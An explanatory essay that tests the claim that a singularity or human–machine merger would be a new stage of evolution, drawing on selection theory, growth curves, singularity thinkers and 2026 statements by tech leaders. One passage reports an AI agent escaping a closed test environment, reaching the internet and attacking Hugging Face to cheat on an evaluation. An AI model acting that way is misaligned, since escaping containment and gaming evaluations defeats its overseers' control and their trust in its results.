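# Would a technological singularity or a merger of humans and machines be a new stage of evolution?

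## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some people claim that humanity is approaching a new stage of evolution, in which people will join with machines or machines will overtake them. They believe either event would rank with the origin of life or of language. The best-known advocate of this claim is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), an interview page from the radio programme Science Friday, describes the idea as man and machine merging "as the next stage of evolution". Kurzweil calls the event the singularity, roughly a point at which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can follow or predict. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already used the word in *Technological Singularity* (1993), where he expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence and called the result a "change comparable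 to the rise of human life on Earth".

Some evolutionary biologists now discuss versions of the claim. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) raises the possibility that humans and AI could evolve into a single "evolutionary individual", a step comparable to the origin of complex cells. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who wrote a 2026 paper on AI systems that could themselves undergo natural selection, worry about a more hostile outcome. In a notice from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which such systems "will replace or at least dominate humans". In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas foresee a mixed society of people and AI agents rather than a fusion or a takeover. They see this society as a later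 step in a series that includes language and writing.

All these versions raise three questions: whether the change will happen, whether it would be evolution in the biologist's sense, and whether it would be better than what came before. Forecasts and engineering are relevant to whether it will happen. Whether it would be evolution depends on what reproduces, what it passes on and what selection acts on. Whether it would be better depends on what is worth having, which cannot be determined from growth curves or family trees.

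Writers often treat the three questions as one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, does so in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He writes that superhuman AI "is going to happen", that people and algorithms are already in a phase of "co-evolution", and that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario", since two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. Altman uses "co-evolution" to mean that algorithms shape people's behaviour and people improve the algorithms. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether anything is reproducing and undergoing selection. People who agree on one question may still disagree on the others. Szathmáry and colleagues think a transition is possible, would count it as evolution and want to prevent it. Émile Torres objects to a merger on other grounds in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, a July 2026 essay in The Nation, asking who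 would own the computers that digital minds run on and whether poor people could join at all.

### Natural selection and its units

The most widely cited statement of what natural selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
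- Differences in reproduction: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations.

While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later refined the condition on heredity in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), pointing out that offspring need to inherit the trait but not the reproductive success. If tall people have more children than short people and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if height stops affecting reproductive success after that.

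One of Lewontin's examples involves no organisms. Spiegelman and colleagues let RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, copy itself in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. Copying errors produced variants, and further copies repeated the errors. One variant resisted a chemical that slows copying. In its presence, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Over 41 minutes, the original doubles ten times and the variant about twenty and a half times, so if they start in equal numbers and supplies last, the variant outnumbers the original by roughly 1,450 to one. Without the chemical, both double every minute, so neither gains on the other.

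The conditions are very permissive. Lewontin noted that they specify no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on by genes or by learning. They do not require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria in surplus broth undergo selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random and that biology draws no important theoretical line between natural and artificial selection. Machines are therefore not ruled out merely because engineers design them and customers choose among them, although selection explains less of the result when new variants are already likely to be improvements.

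A unit of selection is the kind of thing that varies, reproduces and undergoes selection. Units can be nested inside one another. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey observes that honeybee colonies differ, found daughter colonies and resemble their parent colonies, so the colony is a unit of selection. The individual bee is one too, and to some degree so are its cells and the mitochondria inside them, which descend from bacteria. Units at different levels can conflict. Cancer cells, for example, outreproduce other cells by dividing when the others stop, but they damage the body they depend on.

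Philosophers sometimes distinguish replicators from interactors. In the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, a replicator is what gets copied, such as a gene, and an interactor is what meets the environment, such as a deer. People who talk loosely about evolving technology often name an interactor, such as a phone, firm or chatbot, without saying what gets copied.

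Replacement alone is weaker than selection on a new unit. If a disease kills more of one type than another and nobody reproduces, Godfrey-Smith would call this only part of a process of natural selection. Rainey notes that human societies may expand and displace each other, much as grey squirrels displaced red ones in parts of the United Kingdom. Rainey regards this as a largely ecological process because societies, unlike hives, do not leave offspring that resemble them. Similarly, machines that overtook people would change what dominates the planet, but a biologist would still want to see a population of machines, or of human–machine pairs, that reproduces and passes on its differences.

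### Cultural evolution

People inherit much through learning rather than genes, and the study of cultural evolution treats changes in this learned inheritance as an evolutionary process. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, defines culture as any information that individuals acquire socially, including skills, norms, languages and institutional rules. The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution* illustrates the idea with the past tense of "to chide". Some people say "chid" and others "chided", listeners copy what they hear, and if one form spreads better than the other, the language evolves. A child gets its genes only from its parents, but it can learn from teachers, friends, books or strangers online, and learning from peers speeds up change. People also copy selectively, favouring the prestigious or the majority. In humans the results accumulate, so that each generation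 improves on what it received. How closely cultural change matches natural selection is disputed. Lewontin wrote in 1970 that cultural inheritance would serve natural selection as well as any other kind, yet by 1999, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) recounts, Fracchia and Lewontin were arguing that culture has no real counterpart to biological reproduction or selection. Most researchers in the field avoid the strictest form of the analogy and track how the frequencies of cultural traits change. Mesoudi lists as an open question whether AI is now a third form of evolution, beside the genetic and the cultural.

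### Three kinds of growth

Many arguments for a coming new stage start from a rising curve, and different conclusions require different kinds of curve. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, so the doubling time stays fixed. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years, and the formula gives an infinite value at the end of them. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows as it nears a ceiling.

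If x is the size of the quantity, its rate of increase is proportional to x in exponential growth, to x² in the simplest hyperbolic case, and to x(1 − x/K) in logistic growth, where K is the ceiling. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 after five years. With t in years, the exponential quantity is 2^(t/5), the hyperbolic one is 10/(10 − t), and the logistic one, with a ceiling of 10, is 10/(1 + 9 × (4/9)^(t/5)).

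| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 9.9 | 3.9 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 20 | 16 | no value | 7.4 |
| 30 | 64 | no value | 9.4 |
| 50 | 1,024 | no value | 10.0 |

The three curves are nearly indistinguishable for the first five years, and given the measurement errors in real data, a forecaster could fit any of them. The logistic curve keeps getting steeper until it passes half its ceiling, between years 13 and 14, so accelerating growth does not rule out a ceiling.

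Only the hyperbolic curve has a special date, when its value becomes infinite. The exponential curve grows by about 15 per cent a year in year 50, just as it did in year 1, and any apparent bend in it comes from the scale of the graph. Since no physical quantity becomes infinite, a hyperbolic formula has to fail before its date arrives. If it fitted past data well, that would be a reason to expect the pattern to break, but growth could as easily slow down as leap ahead.

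Altman's post shows how easily the terms are confused. Altman writes that hardware is improving exponentially, that the number of smart people working on AI is also growing exponentially, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast". If the two multiply each other's effect, the product is still an ordinary exponential with a shorter doubling time. For example, if two quantities each double every two years, their product doubles every year. A true double exponential has a second exponential in its exponent, as in the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. It eventually outgrows any ordinary exponential but is still finite at every date.

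### Four things "a new stage" can mean

The word "stage" covers at least four different ideas, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A new stage can mean a period of history in which change happens much faster. Kurzweil says in Edge's *The Singularity* that "it's the nature of evolution that it accelerates". Faster change need not involve a new mechanism. Mesoudi's example of rapid cumulative culture is powered flight, which went from the Wright brothers to the Moon landing in 66 years while people went on learning from one another as they always had.

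A more demanding idea is that a new stage of evolution requires a new way of storing and passing on information. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Szathmáry introduced the major evolutionary transitions, a short list of turning points in the history of life. They defined these transitions mainly by such changes, and included human language. Evans and colleagues base their case for AI largely on this idea. They see large language models, which learn from the accumulated record of human communication, as extending what writing and bureaucracy did when they moved social knowledge out of individual heads. It is hard to say what AI adds to inheritance that libraries and schools did not already provide.

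Biologists now put more weight on the appearance of a new kind of individual. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes these events as changes that "alter the units of evolution themselves". The usual sign is that things that once reproduced independently can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as happened when two microbes became the complex cell. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) notes that language does not meet this standard, because the move to human societies with language did not join free-living beings into a higher-level individual. Critics of the 1995 list have complained that it mixed two sorts of event. A merger of humans and machines could likewise transform how information is handled without creating a new individual. At present, people can still reproduce without their devices.

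Finally, "a new stage" can mean a rise in value. Kurzweil uses it this way when he says that progressing ever faster is part of the "destiny of evolution" and dismisses being content with humans as they are as misplaced nostalgia. Nothing in Lewontin's conditions supports this meaning. The resistant RNA, for example, was better at copying itself only in the presence of one chemical. Mesoudi reports that social scientists of the early twentieth century turned away from evolution partly because they wrongly took it to imply inevitable progress along fixed stages, when its usual pattern is a branching tree. According to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, simpler levels of organisation persist alongside more complex ones after a transition, so even a genuine transition would not show that humans had become obsolete.

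An answer under one of these meanings leaves the other three open, and what follows tests the claim under each.

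## What people mean by the singularity

In its usual loose sense, the singularity combines several older ideas. The earliest of them did not involve intelligent machines at all.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have spoken of a singularity in human history. The evidence is one sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam put other remarks by von Neumann in quotation marks but not this one, so the wording may be Ulam's own.

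*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected an "intelligence explosion", and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear in the twentieth century. The definition is stricter than the argument requires, because a machine that was better than everyone at designing machines but poor at diplomacy could start the explosion without being ultraintelligent.

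Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for the arrival of intelligences greater than our own. In a January 1983 column for the magazine Omni, partly reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that people would soon create such intelligences and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As a writer, he also complained that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress and keep the world intelligible.

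Ten years later, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It would result from creating greater-than-human intelligence by any of four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the users count as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain. A merger of human and machine is therefore one way to reach Vinge's singularity. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If it failed to happen, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, leaving very powerful computers that never "woke up".

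Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. The distinction matters for the claims of 2026 because some people who say the singularity has begun point to rapid change, not superhuman minds.

Ray Kurzweil, who took up the term in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, treats the merger of humans and machines as part of the singularity. He expects AI to reach human level around 2029 and keep accelerating until people and computers essentially merge around 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

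### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted these ideas into three schools of thought. Each has a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
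| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict what follows | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level | Good, Yudkowsky |

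The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superior mind. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim that such minds would push progress well above the old curve. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, because someone who thinks nothing after the event is predictable cannot also predict a surge in progress.

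Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for machines matching people and 2045 for the merger, are hard to reconcile with the other two schools. If Good's feedback loop is strong, sixteen years between the two events seems very long. If Vinge's strong claim is right, nobody in 2005 could have known what 2045 would hold. A chart on which AI keeps doubling at a constant rate supports the first school's strong claim. But the longer the rate stays constant after machines start doing AI research, the weaker the third school's strong claim becomes.

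Yudkowsky also discusses an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. They defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. This is the midpoint of a logistic curve. He objects that the definition comes with no argument for why that moment would matter.

### Infinity, horizons and points

A mathematical singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, as the hyperbolic formula does on the date when its value becomes infinite. Neither Ulam's sentence nor Vinge's essay includes such a formula, and Vinge's phrase "exponential runaway" describes growth that doesn't become infinite on any date. Near an "essential singularity" in the technical sense, a function of a complex variable comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Taken literally, the phrase would therefore imply wild behaviour instead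 of a smooth climb to infinity, but with no function to apply it to, it can only be a figure of speech.

The metaphor, then, describes nothing physical if taken literally, but a formula's breakdown can still coincide with a violent change. Vinge compared the approach of the singularity to a shock in a compressible flow, such as the thin front of compressed air ahead of a supersonic aircraft. In the simplest equation for such a front, which leaves out friction within the fluid, the steepness s increases at the rate s². This is the hyperbolic law again, so a front that starts with steepness s₀ becomes infinitely steep at time 1/s₀. In real air, friction keeps the steepness finite, and a strong shock settles at a width of less than a thousandth of a millimetre, but the jump in pressure across it can still break windows.

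Unpredictability raises a different problem because it depends on who is predicting. Vinge explained the name to the writer Kevin Kelly, in a remark that Elon University reproduces, by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". But a superhuman mind might easily forecast the same events, and even people could predict some things. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. Yet a beginner who cannot guess a single move can predict that Deep Blue will win. Vinge himself made forecasts beyond the singularity, writing in the 1993 essay that superhuman minds will communicate at far higher rates than speech allows, and will copy and merge parts of themselves. The defensible version of the claim is that human forecasts will get much worse,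 about some things more than others.

People could reach the singularity if it resembles a black hole's event horizon, which a traveller can cross, but not if it resembles the horizon at sea, which moves with the ship. If the singularity is just the limit of human foresight, say twenty years ahead, it recedes by a year every year. Vinge's singularity is more like the event horizon, because it depends on the creation of superhuman minds, which either happens or does not. The distance that people can see ahead should therefore shrink as the event approaches. Vinge reported something like this among science-fiction writers, who had once placed the unimaginable millions of years away and now found it close. Someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing the horizon, so by analogy, we could already have passed the singularity even if daily life seems ordinary.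 Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass and spin, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

A gradual process can also look like a point in time if the timescale is long enough. The rise of humankind, Vinge's favourite comparison, took many human lifetimes but was abrupt relative to the history of life. Vinge expected the singularity to be abrupt even on a human timescale, and asked what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. Others expect the same feedback loop to run slowly. According to *What are the differences between a singularity*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff.

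Gradual change can also cross a sharp threshold. Suppose, following Yudkowsky's strong claim, that each AI improvement sets off 0.9 further improvements on average. One improvement then leads to nine more in total before the chain dies out. At 0.99 it leads to 99 more, and above 1 the chain can continue indefinitely unless the average changes. The average could creep from 0.99 to 1.01 over several years, and nobody would notice anything unusual on the day it passed 1. A plain exponential curve has no such threshold, so anyone who uses one to date a singularity has to choose the date themselves.

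### The declarations of 2026

Several leaders of technology companies said in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*), and in July he wrote much the same in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. As reported, neither remark included a definition, so it is hard to say what observation would refute either one. Under Vinge's definition, Musk would be wrong if no superhuman intelligence yet existed.

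Sam Altman of OpenAI said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the podcast *Relentless* in July. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took this to mean that AI had reached the threshold at which it can improve itself, which is close to Good's idea. On that reading, the claim would be false if AI companies could stop using AI in their own research without slowing down much, or if better models did not bring the next advance sooner. AI does much of the work now. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But this share does not measure how much faster each generation of models produces the next.

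Altman has also described a much milder event. In the June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon but expected the transformation to be gradual, with each new AI ability soon becoming routine. Altman and Vinge both give superhuman intelligence the central role, but they differ about what people would experience. Vinge expected a runaway that would surprise even the researchers who set it off, escape human control and end the human era. In Altman's version, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, the change begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that any new ability can then count as further proof that the singularity has arrived, which is a drawback of this version. Altman also said in July that the change was still part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point.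 If so, "this is the moment" would have been just as justified a year earlier or later.

Days before the podcast appeared, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not proof of a singularity. Jackson said that AI would have to escape control, but also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models were still trying to complete a task that people had assigned, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. This is a good reply to anyone who sees the breach as a sign of Vinge's runaway "beyond any hope of control". It is a weaker reply to the claim about self-improvement, because Good's machine need not have its own goals, and Good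 hoped it would be docile.

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, meant something more modest when they and a colleague wrote in an investor letter of 19 August that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" (Stripe, 2026). They call the term fuzzy, distance themselves from "millenarian forecasts" and explain that they had seen a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start new firms. They add that the world is becoming harder to predict. This is the core view of the accelerating-change school, close to von Neumann's remark and far from the view of Vinge, who would have required a superhuman mind. Gizmodo's *What if this was how you found out the singularity has begun* dismissed new firm creation as the only meaningful evidence on offer. The Collisons' date is a convention, but they could be wrong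 about the break in trend. If firm creation fell back to its earlier path within a few years, they would have mistaken a surge for what they call a "phase change".

The singularity was already a theme at Stripe's conference in the spring, where Patrick Collison announced that it was day 119 of the singularity. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Friedman, a technology investor now at Meta, accepts the label but calls the present "the beginning slow part before it elbows up with self-improvement". He explains that AI companies are trying to automate the work of improving models, but progress still has to wait while researchers hold meetings and sleep. Friedman thus places the start of the singularity before the feedback loop that Good uses to define it. Gross, who also works at Meta, says "we don't really know what a singularity is".

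Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case that the singularity has begun, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund on 17 October. Clark (2026) published the text in *Import AI 477* as "Inside the Event Horizon" and wrote in the introduction that it was evident "we're in the early stages of the singularity". According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, Clark said in the lecture that convincing evidence that it had begun had arrived this year, and he expected the pace of "not just AI, but science as a whole" to increase. Kahn adds that Clark cited Vinge for the idea that AI would speed up science until people struggle to keep up. That is a weaker condition than having to discard all models of the future, and Clark did not treat the future as unknowable, since the lecture included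 an economic scenario for 2030.

Clark also distinguishes the singularity from the intelligence explosion. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) reports that in May Clark suggested AI might be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028. ABC Color's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026) reports that in the autumn Clark joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in asking governments for laws to prevent an intelligence explosion. Clark can announce the singularity while trying to prevent an intelligence explosion because Clark uses "singularity" to mean the acceleration of science, rather than as another name for Good's explosion.

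Mathematics already comes close to meeting Clark's condition. In October OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn notes that people may need months or years to understand the proofs. Extending the claim to science as a whole is a bigger step, because much of science depends on experiments, clinical trials and equipment that take time however clever the researcher is. If new drugs and materials were still arriving at the old rate several years from now, Clark would have been wrong about the singularity, even if he was right about mathematics.

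Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been more cautious. As quoted in Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27*, he expects that people looking back at this time "will realize that we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". He is predicting that AI will continue to become more capable, but he leaves open how quickly. Nothing that happens in 2026 could refute this prediction, though a long plateau in what AI can do would count heavily against it.

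## Schemes that make a human–machine merger the next stage of evolution

Some writers treat a merger of humans and machines as the latest step in a sequence that runs back to the first cells, or even the first atoms. They reason that if every earlier step followed the same rule, the rule can show what comes next. As recently as 2026, the futurist John Smart wrote in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* that people are working with AI on "a new symbiotic evolutionary developmental transition on Earth". Such schemes go back at least to the 1940s and differ mainly in the rule that divides one stage from the next.

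### Complexity and consciousness

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, in *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), argued that humanity was forming a new layer around the Earth, an "envelope of thinking substance" above the living one. He called it the noosphere, from the Greek for mind. In his account, lines of descent had always spread apart like the ribs of a fan until humans became able to reflect, or to know that they know. Reflective beings can communicate and pool what they learn, so human groups began to converge, and the planet's limited surface keeps pressing them closer together.

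Teilhard included machines in this union. He thought that all the machines on Earth were coming to form a single mechanism, and that radio, television and "those astonishing electronic computers" were helping to give humanity a common brain. People would keep their separate bodies. Perhaps after several million years, humanity would become fully centred on itself and then escape space and time towards a final centre. In his book *The Phenomenon of Man*, he called this culmination Omega, or the Omega Point.

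Teilhard's rule is a law of "consciousness and complexity", by which consciousness rises as more numerous and better organised elements combine. He applies it both to the diverging lines in his fan, which are mostly species, and to converging human groups, which belong to one species and could always interbreed. The convergence of these groups therefore does not reverse the branching of the tree of life. Once humanity forms a single whole, it has nothing left to combine with, and Teilhard accepts that the law "will have ceased to operate". He therefore gives a separate argument for the final centre, that people who foresaw total extinction could not go on working unless something of their work survived. This does not show that anything will survive, because people may find extinction unbearable and still go extinct.

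Some scholars still defend the idea of the noosphere. In *Teilhard’s Formation of the Noosphere*, Vidal (2021) commented on the whole 1947 essay to update it in light of current science. Vidal belongs to a research group in Brussels where Francis Heylighen has developed a similar idea, the global brain, from a different rule.

### New levels of control

That rule comes from Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born physicist and computer scientist, who defined stages by control. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, Turchin and Cliff Joslyn describe how copies of any system S, possibly with variations, can join in a larger system S′, which also has a mechanism that controls what the copies do and how they multiply. They call the creation of S′ a metasystem transition. The standard example is cells joining to form a body.

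Turchin and Joslyn also state the rule in terms of activities. If A is the highest activity in a system, the next stage adds A′, the control of A. Movement controls position, and simple reflexes control movement. Complex reflexes control simple ones, learned association controls the reflexes, human thinking controls association, and culture controls human thinking.

*The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1989), on the Principia Cybernetica Web, predicts that the next stage of evolution will be "human super-beings", formed by people connecting their nervous systems directly to one another. Another page on the site includes machines in the connection and leaves open whether the result would be one being or a society of beings.

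Turchin and Joslyn apply their rule consistently, but far too much satisfies it. They count the formation of an army from conscripts as a metasystem transition. They also count the arrival of Fortran, an early programming language, because its translator program controls the writing of other programs. They call only large-scale transitions major evolutionary events, but the only measure of scale they define is the number of systems that join. By that measure, the formation of an army of a million conscripts is a larger transition than the origin of an early animal with a few thousand cells.

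The rule also requires something to control the people in a merger, so wiring them together would not be enough. Yet Turchin and Joslyn's manifesto treats each member's free will as "an inviolable foundation". They point out that cells go on metabolising and dividing inside a body. But a healthy body strictly limits when its cells divide. The comparison suggests that members of a super-being would lose much of the freedom that Turchin and Joslyn want to keep.

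Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), builds on Turchin's theory and sees the future web as a brain for humanity. The main mechanism is stigmergy, unintended collaboration through the traces people leave in a shared environment. For example, the web can learn from its users' activity which answers are useful, and people can build on what strangers have posted. Heylighen dates the transition to around 2040 by extending a hyperbolic curve.

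Stigmergy works without anyone in charge, so it is hard to see what the new level of control would be. Turchin and Joslyn could reply that control doesn't require a separate controller, since in the earliest multicellular organisms it was little more than holding the cells together. But if that is enough, villages and postal services already had this kind of control, and the global brain is not the next stage.

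Heylighen also expected the world to form one superorganism, partly because he thought different political and ethical systems rest on the same basic values. Ronfeldt (2025), in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, objects that global networks have not made values more alike, and that several competing superorganisms now look more likely. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2026), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that AI systems will connect their users, cloud platforms and networked devices into one or more global brains, which will develop goals of their own.

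### New stores of information

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs, which he kept in his 2024 sequel. He defines evolution as the creation of patterns of increasing order. He writes that each epoch "uses the information-processing methods of the previous epoch to create the next". His chart also shows where the information is stored.

| Epoch | Where the information sits | What opens the next epoch |
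|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | DNA evolves |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains evolve |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | Technology evolves |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software designs | Technology masters the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | No new store; technology absorbs the methods of biology | Greatly expanded intelligence spreads through the universe |
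| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | |

In each of Kurzweil's first four epochs, information is stored in a new place. The fifth instead combines neural patterns and technological designs, which both exist already, and increases capacity and speed. Kurzweil contrasts the brain's hundred trillion slow connections with electronic signals, which travel about three million times as fast as signals in nerves. That difference is enormous, but it is one of degree, and differences of degree do not start a new epoch elsewhere in the list. Epoch three covers everything from the first nervous systems to the human brain, and epoch four everything from stone tools to the internet. Epoch six is defined differently again, mainly by a spread through space.

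The information stores in the chart also differ in whether and how they pass information on. Atoms leave no offspring, so epoch one is not evolution by Lewontin's conditions. Organisms pass DNA to their offspring, but what a brain learns is lost when it dies unless others pick it up. Language and writing, which let people pass on what they learn, have no epoch of their own.

Kurzweil could fix the list by saying that neural patterns can be copied in epoch five. He expects machines to download skills from one another and eventually from people. If people could also receive skills this way, one person's ability could pass to another without teaching or practice, which would change how information is transmitted. The start of the epoch would then depend on machines that can read these patterns from one brain and write them into another, not on chip speed.

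Another difficulty is that the merger Kurzweil forecasts would come close to replacing biological intelligence. On Edge, he calls the merger "the cutting edge of evolution on our planet". But in the 2005 book he expects that by 2100 the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. The biological part would then contribute about one part in 10²⁴.

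In *Information in the Biosphere*, Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) set a stricter rule, under which a transition must bring a new replicator. Their sequence runs from RNA to DNA to human language to binary code. The copying error rate is roughly one per ten thousand to a million units for RNA and one per hundred million to ten billion for DNA. For digital copying, it can be as low as one in 10¹⁷.

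Binary code meets this rule. A critic could object that it mostly re-encodes words, sounds and pictures that already existed, and could cite Gillings and colleagues' estimate that digital formats held under 1 per cent of humanity's recorded information in the mid-1980s and over 99 per cent three decades later. But the move from RNA to DNA also put existing information into a more durable medium, and biologists count it as a major transition.

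The new replicator, however, is digital information, and the claim that humans and machines are merging is a separate one. Gillings and colleagues cite cochlear implants, autopilots and the third of American marriages that began online as evidence that the merger has begun. They leave open whether the biological and digital codes will compete through natural selection or form a superorganism that divides the work between them. People still do much of the selecting, for instance when they repost a message or edit a Wikipedia page. Gillings and colleagues call this process more Lamarckian than Darwinian because most of the changes are directed rather than random.

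The biosphere holds far more information than computers do by Gillings and colleagues' own figures, although their abstract describes the two amounts as similar in magnitude. Computers held about 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014, some 500 times as much as the genomes of everyone alive. But the DNA in all the cells on Earth comes to about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes, more than two million billion times the digital total. Gillings and colleagues expect digital storage to catch up in about 110 years if it keeps growing by 30 to 38 per cent a year, but that estimate assumes 38 per cent. At 30 per cent, it would take about 135 years.

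Both totals include vast numbers of copies, since the cells of one body carry nearly the same DNA and many computers store the same film. Comparing rates of transmission instead of amounts stored also favours biology. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) gives a rough estimate of 10²⁴ bits a second for living things, about a billion times the rate for technology. If the rule is about new replicators, quantity doesn't matter, because DNA was already a new replicator when there was very little of it.

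In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark sorts life by whether it can redesign its "hardware" (its body) and its "software" (its skills and knowledge). Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution produces both their hardware and their software. Humans are Life 2.0, because they can learn new software but not redesign their bodies. Life 3.0 could redesign both. The rule is clear but allows for degrees, and Tegmark suggests that pacemakers and artificial knees might already make people Life 2.1. A merged human could qualify as Life 3.0, but so could a machine with no human part.

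### The shared argument

Despite their different vocabularies, the schemes that predict a merger make much the same argument:

- Information processing has risen through a series of stages.
- Each stage produced the next.
- A merger of humans and machines would differ from the present in the way that each stage differed from the one before.
- The merger is therefore the next stage.

In his 1961 review of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, the biologist Peter Medawar attacked the idea of a general rise in evolution. He found no scientific evidence that evolution has a main track or "privileged axis". Teilhard had identified one by following the growth of brains and setting aside lineages without them, such as plants. Medawar also denied that complexity is the kind of quantity that can grow in geometrical progression, as Teilhard said it did.

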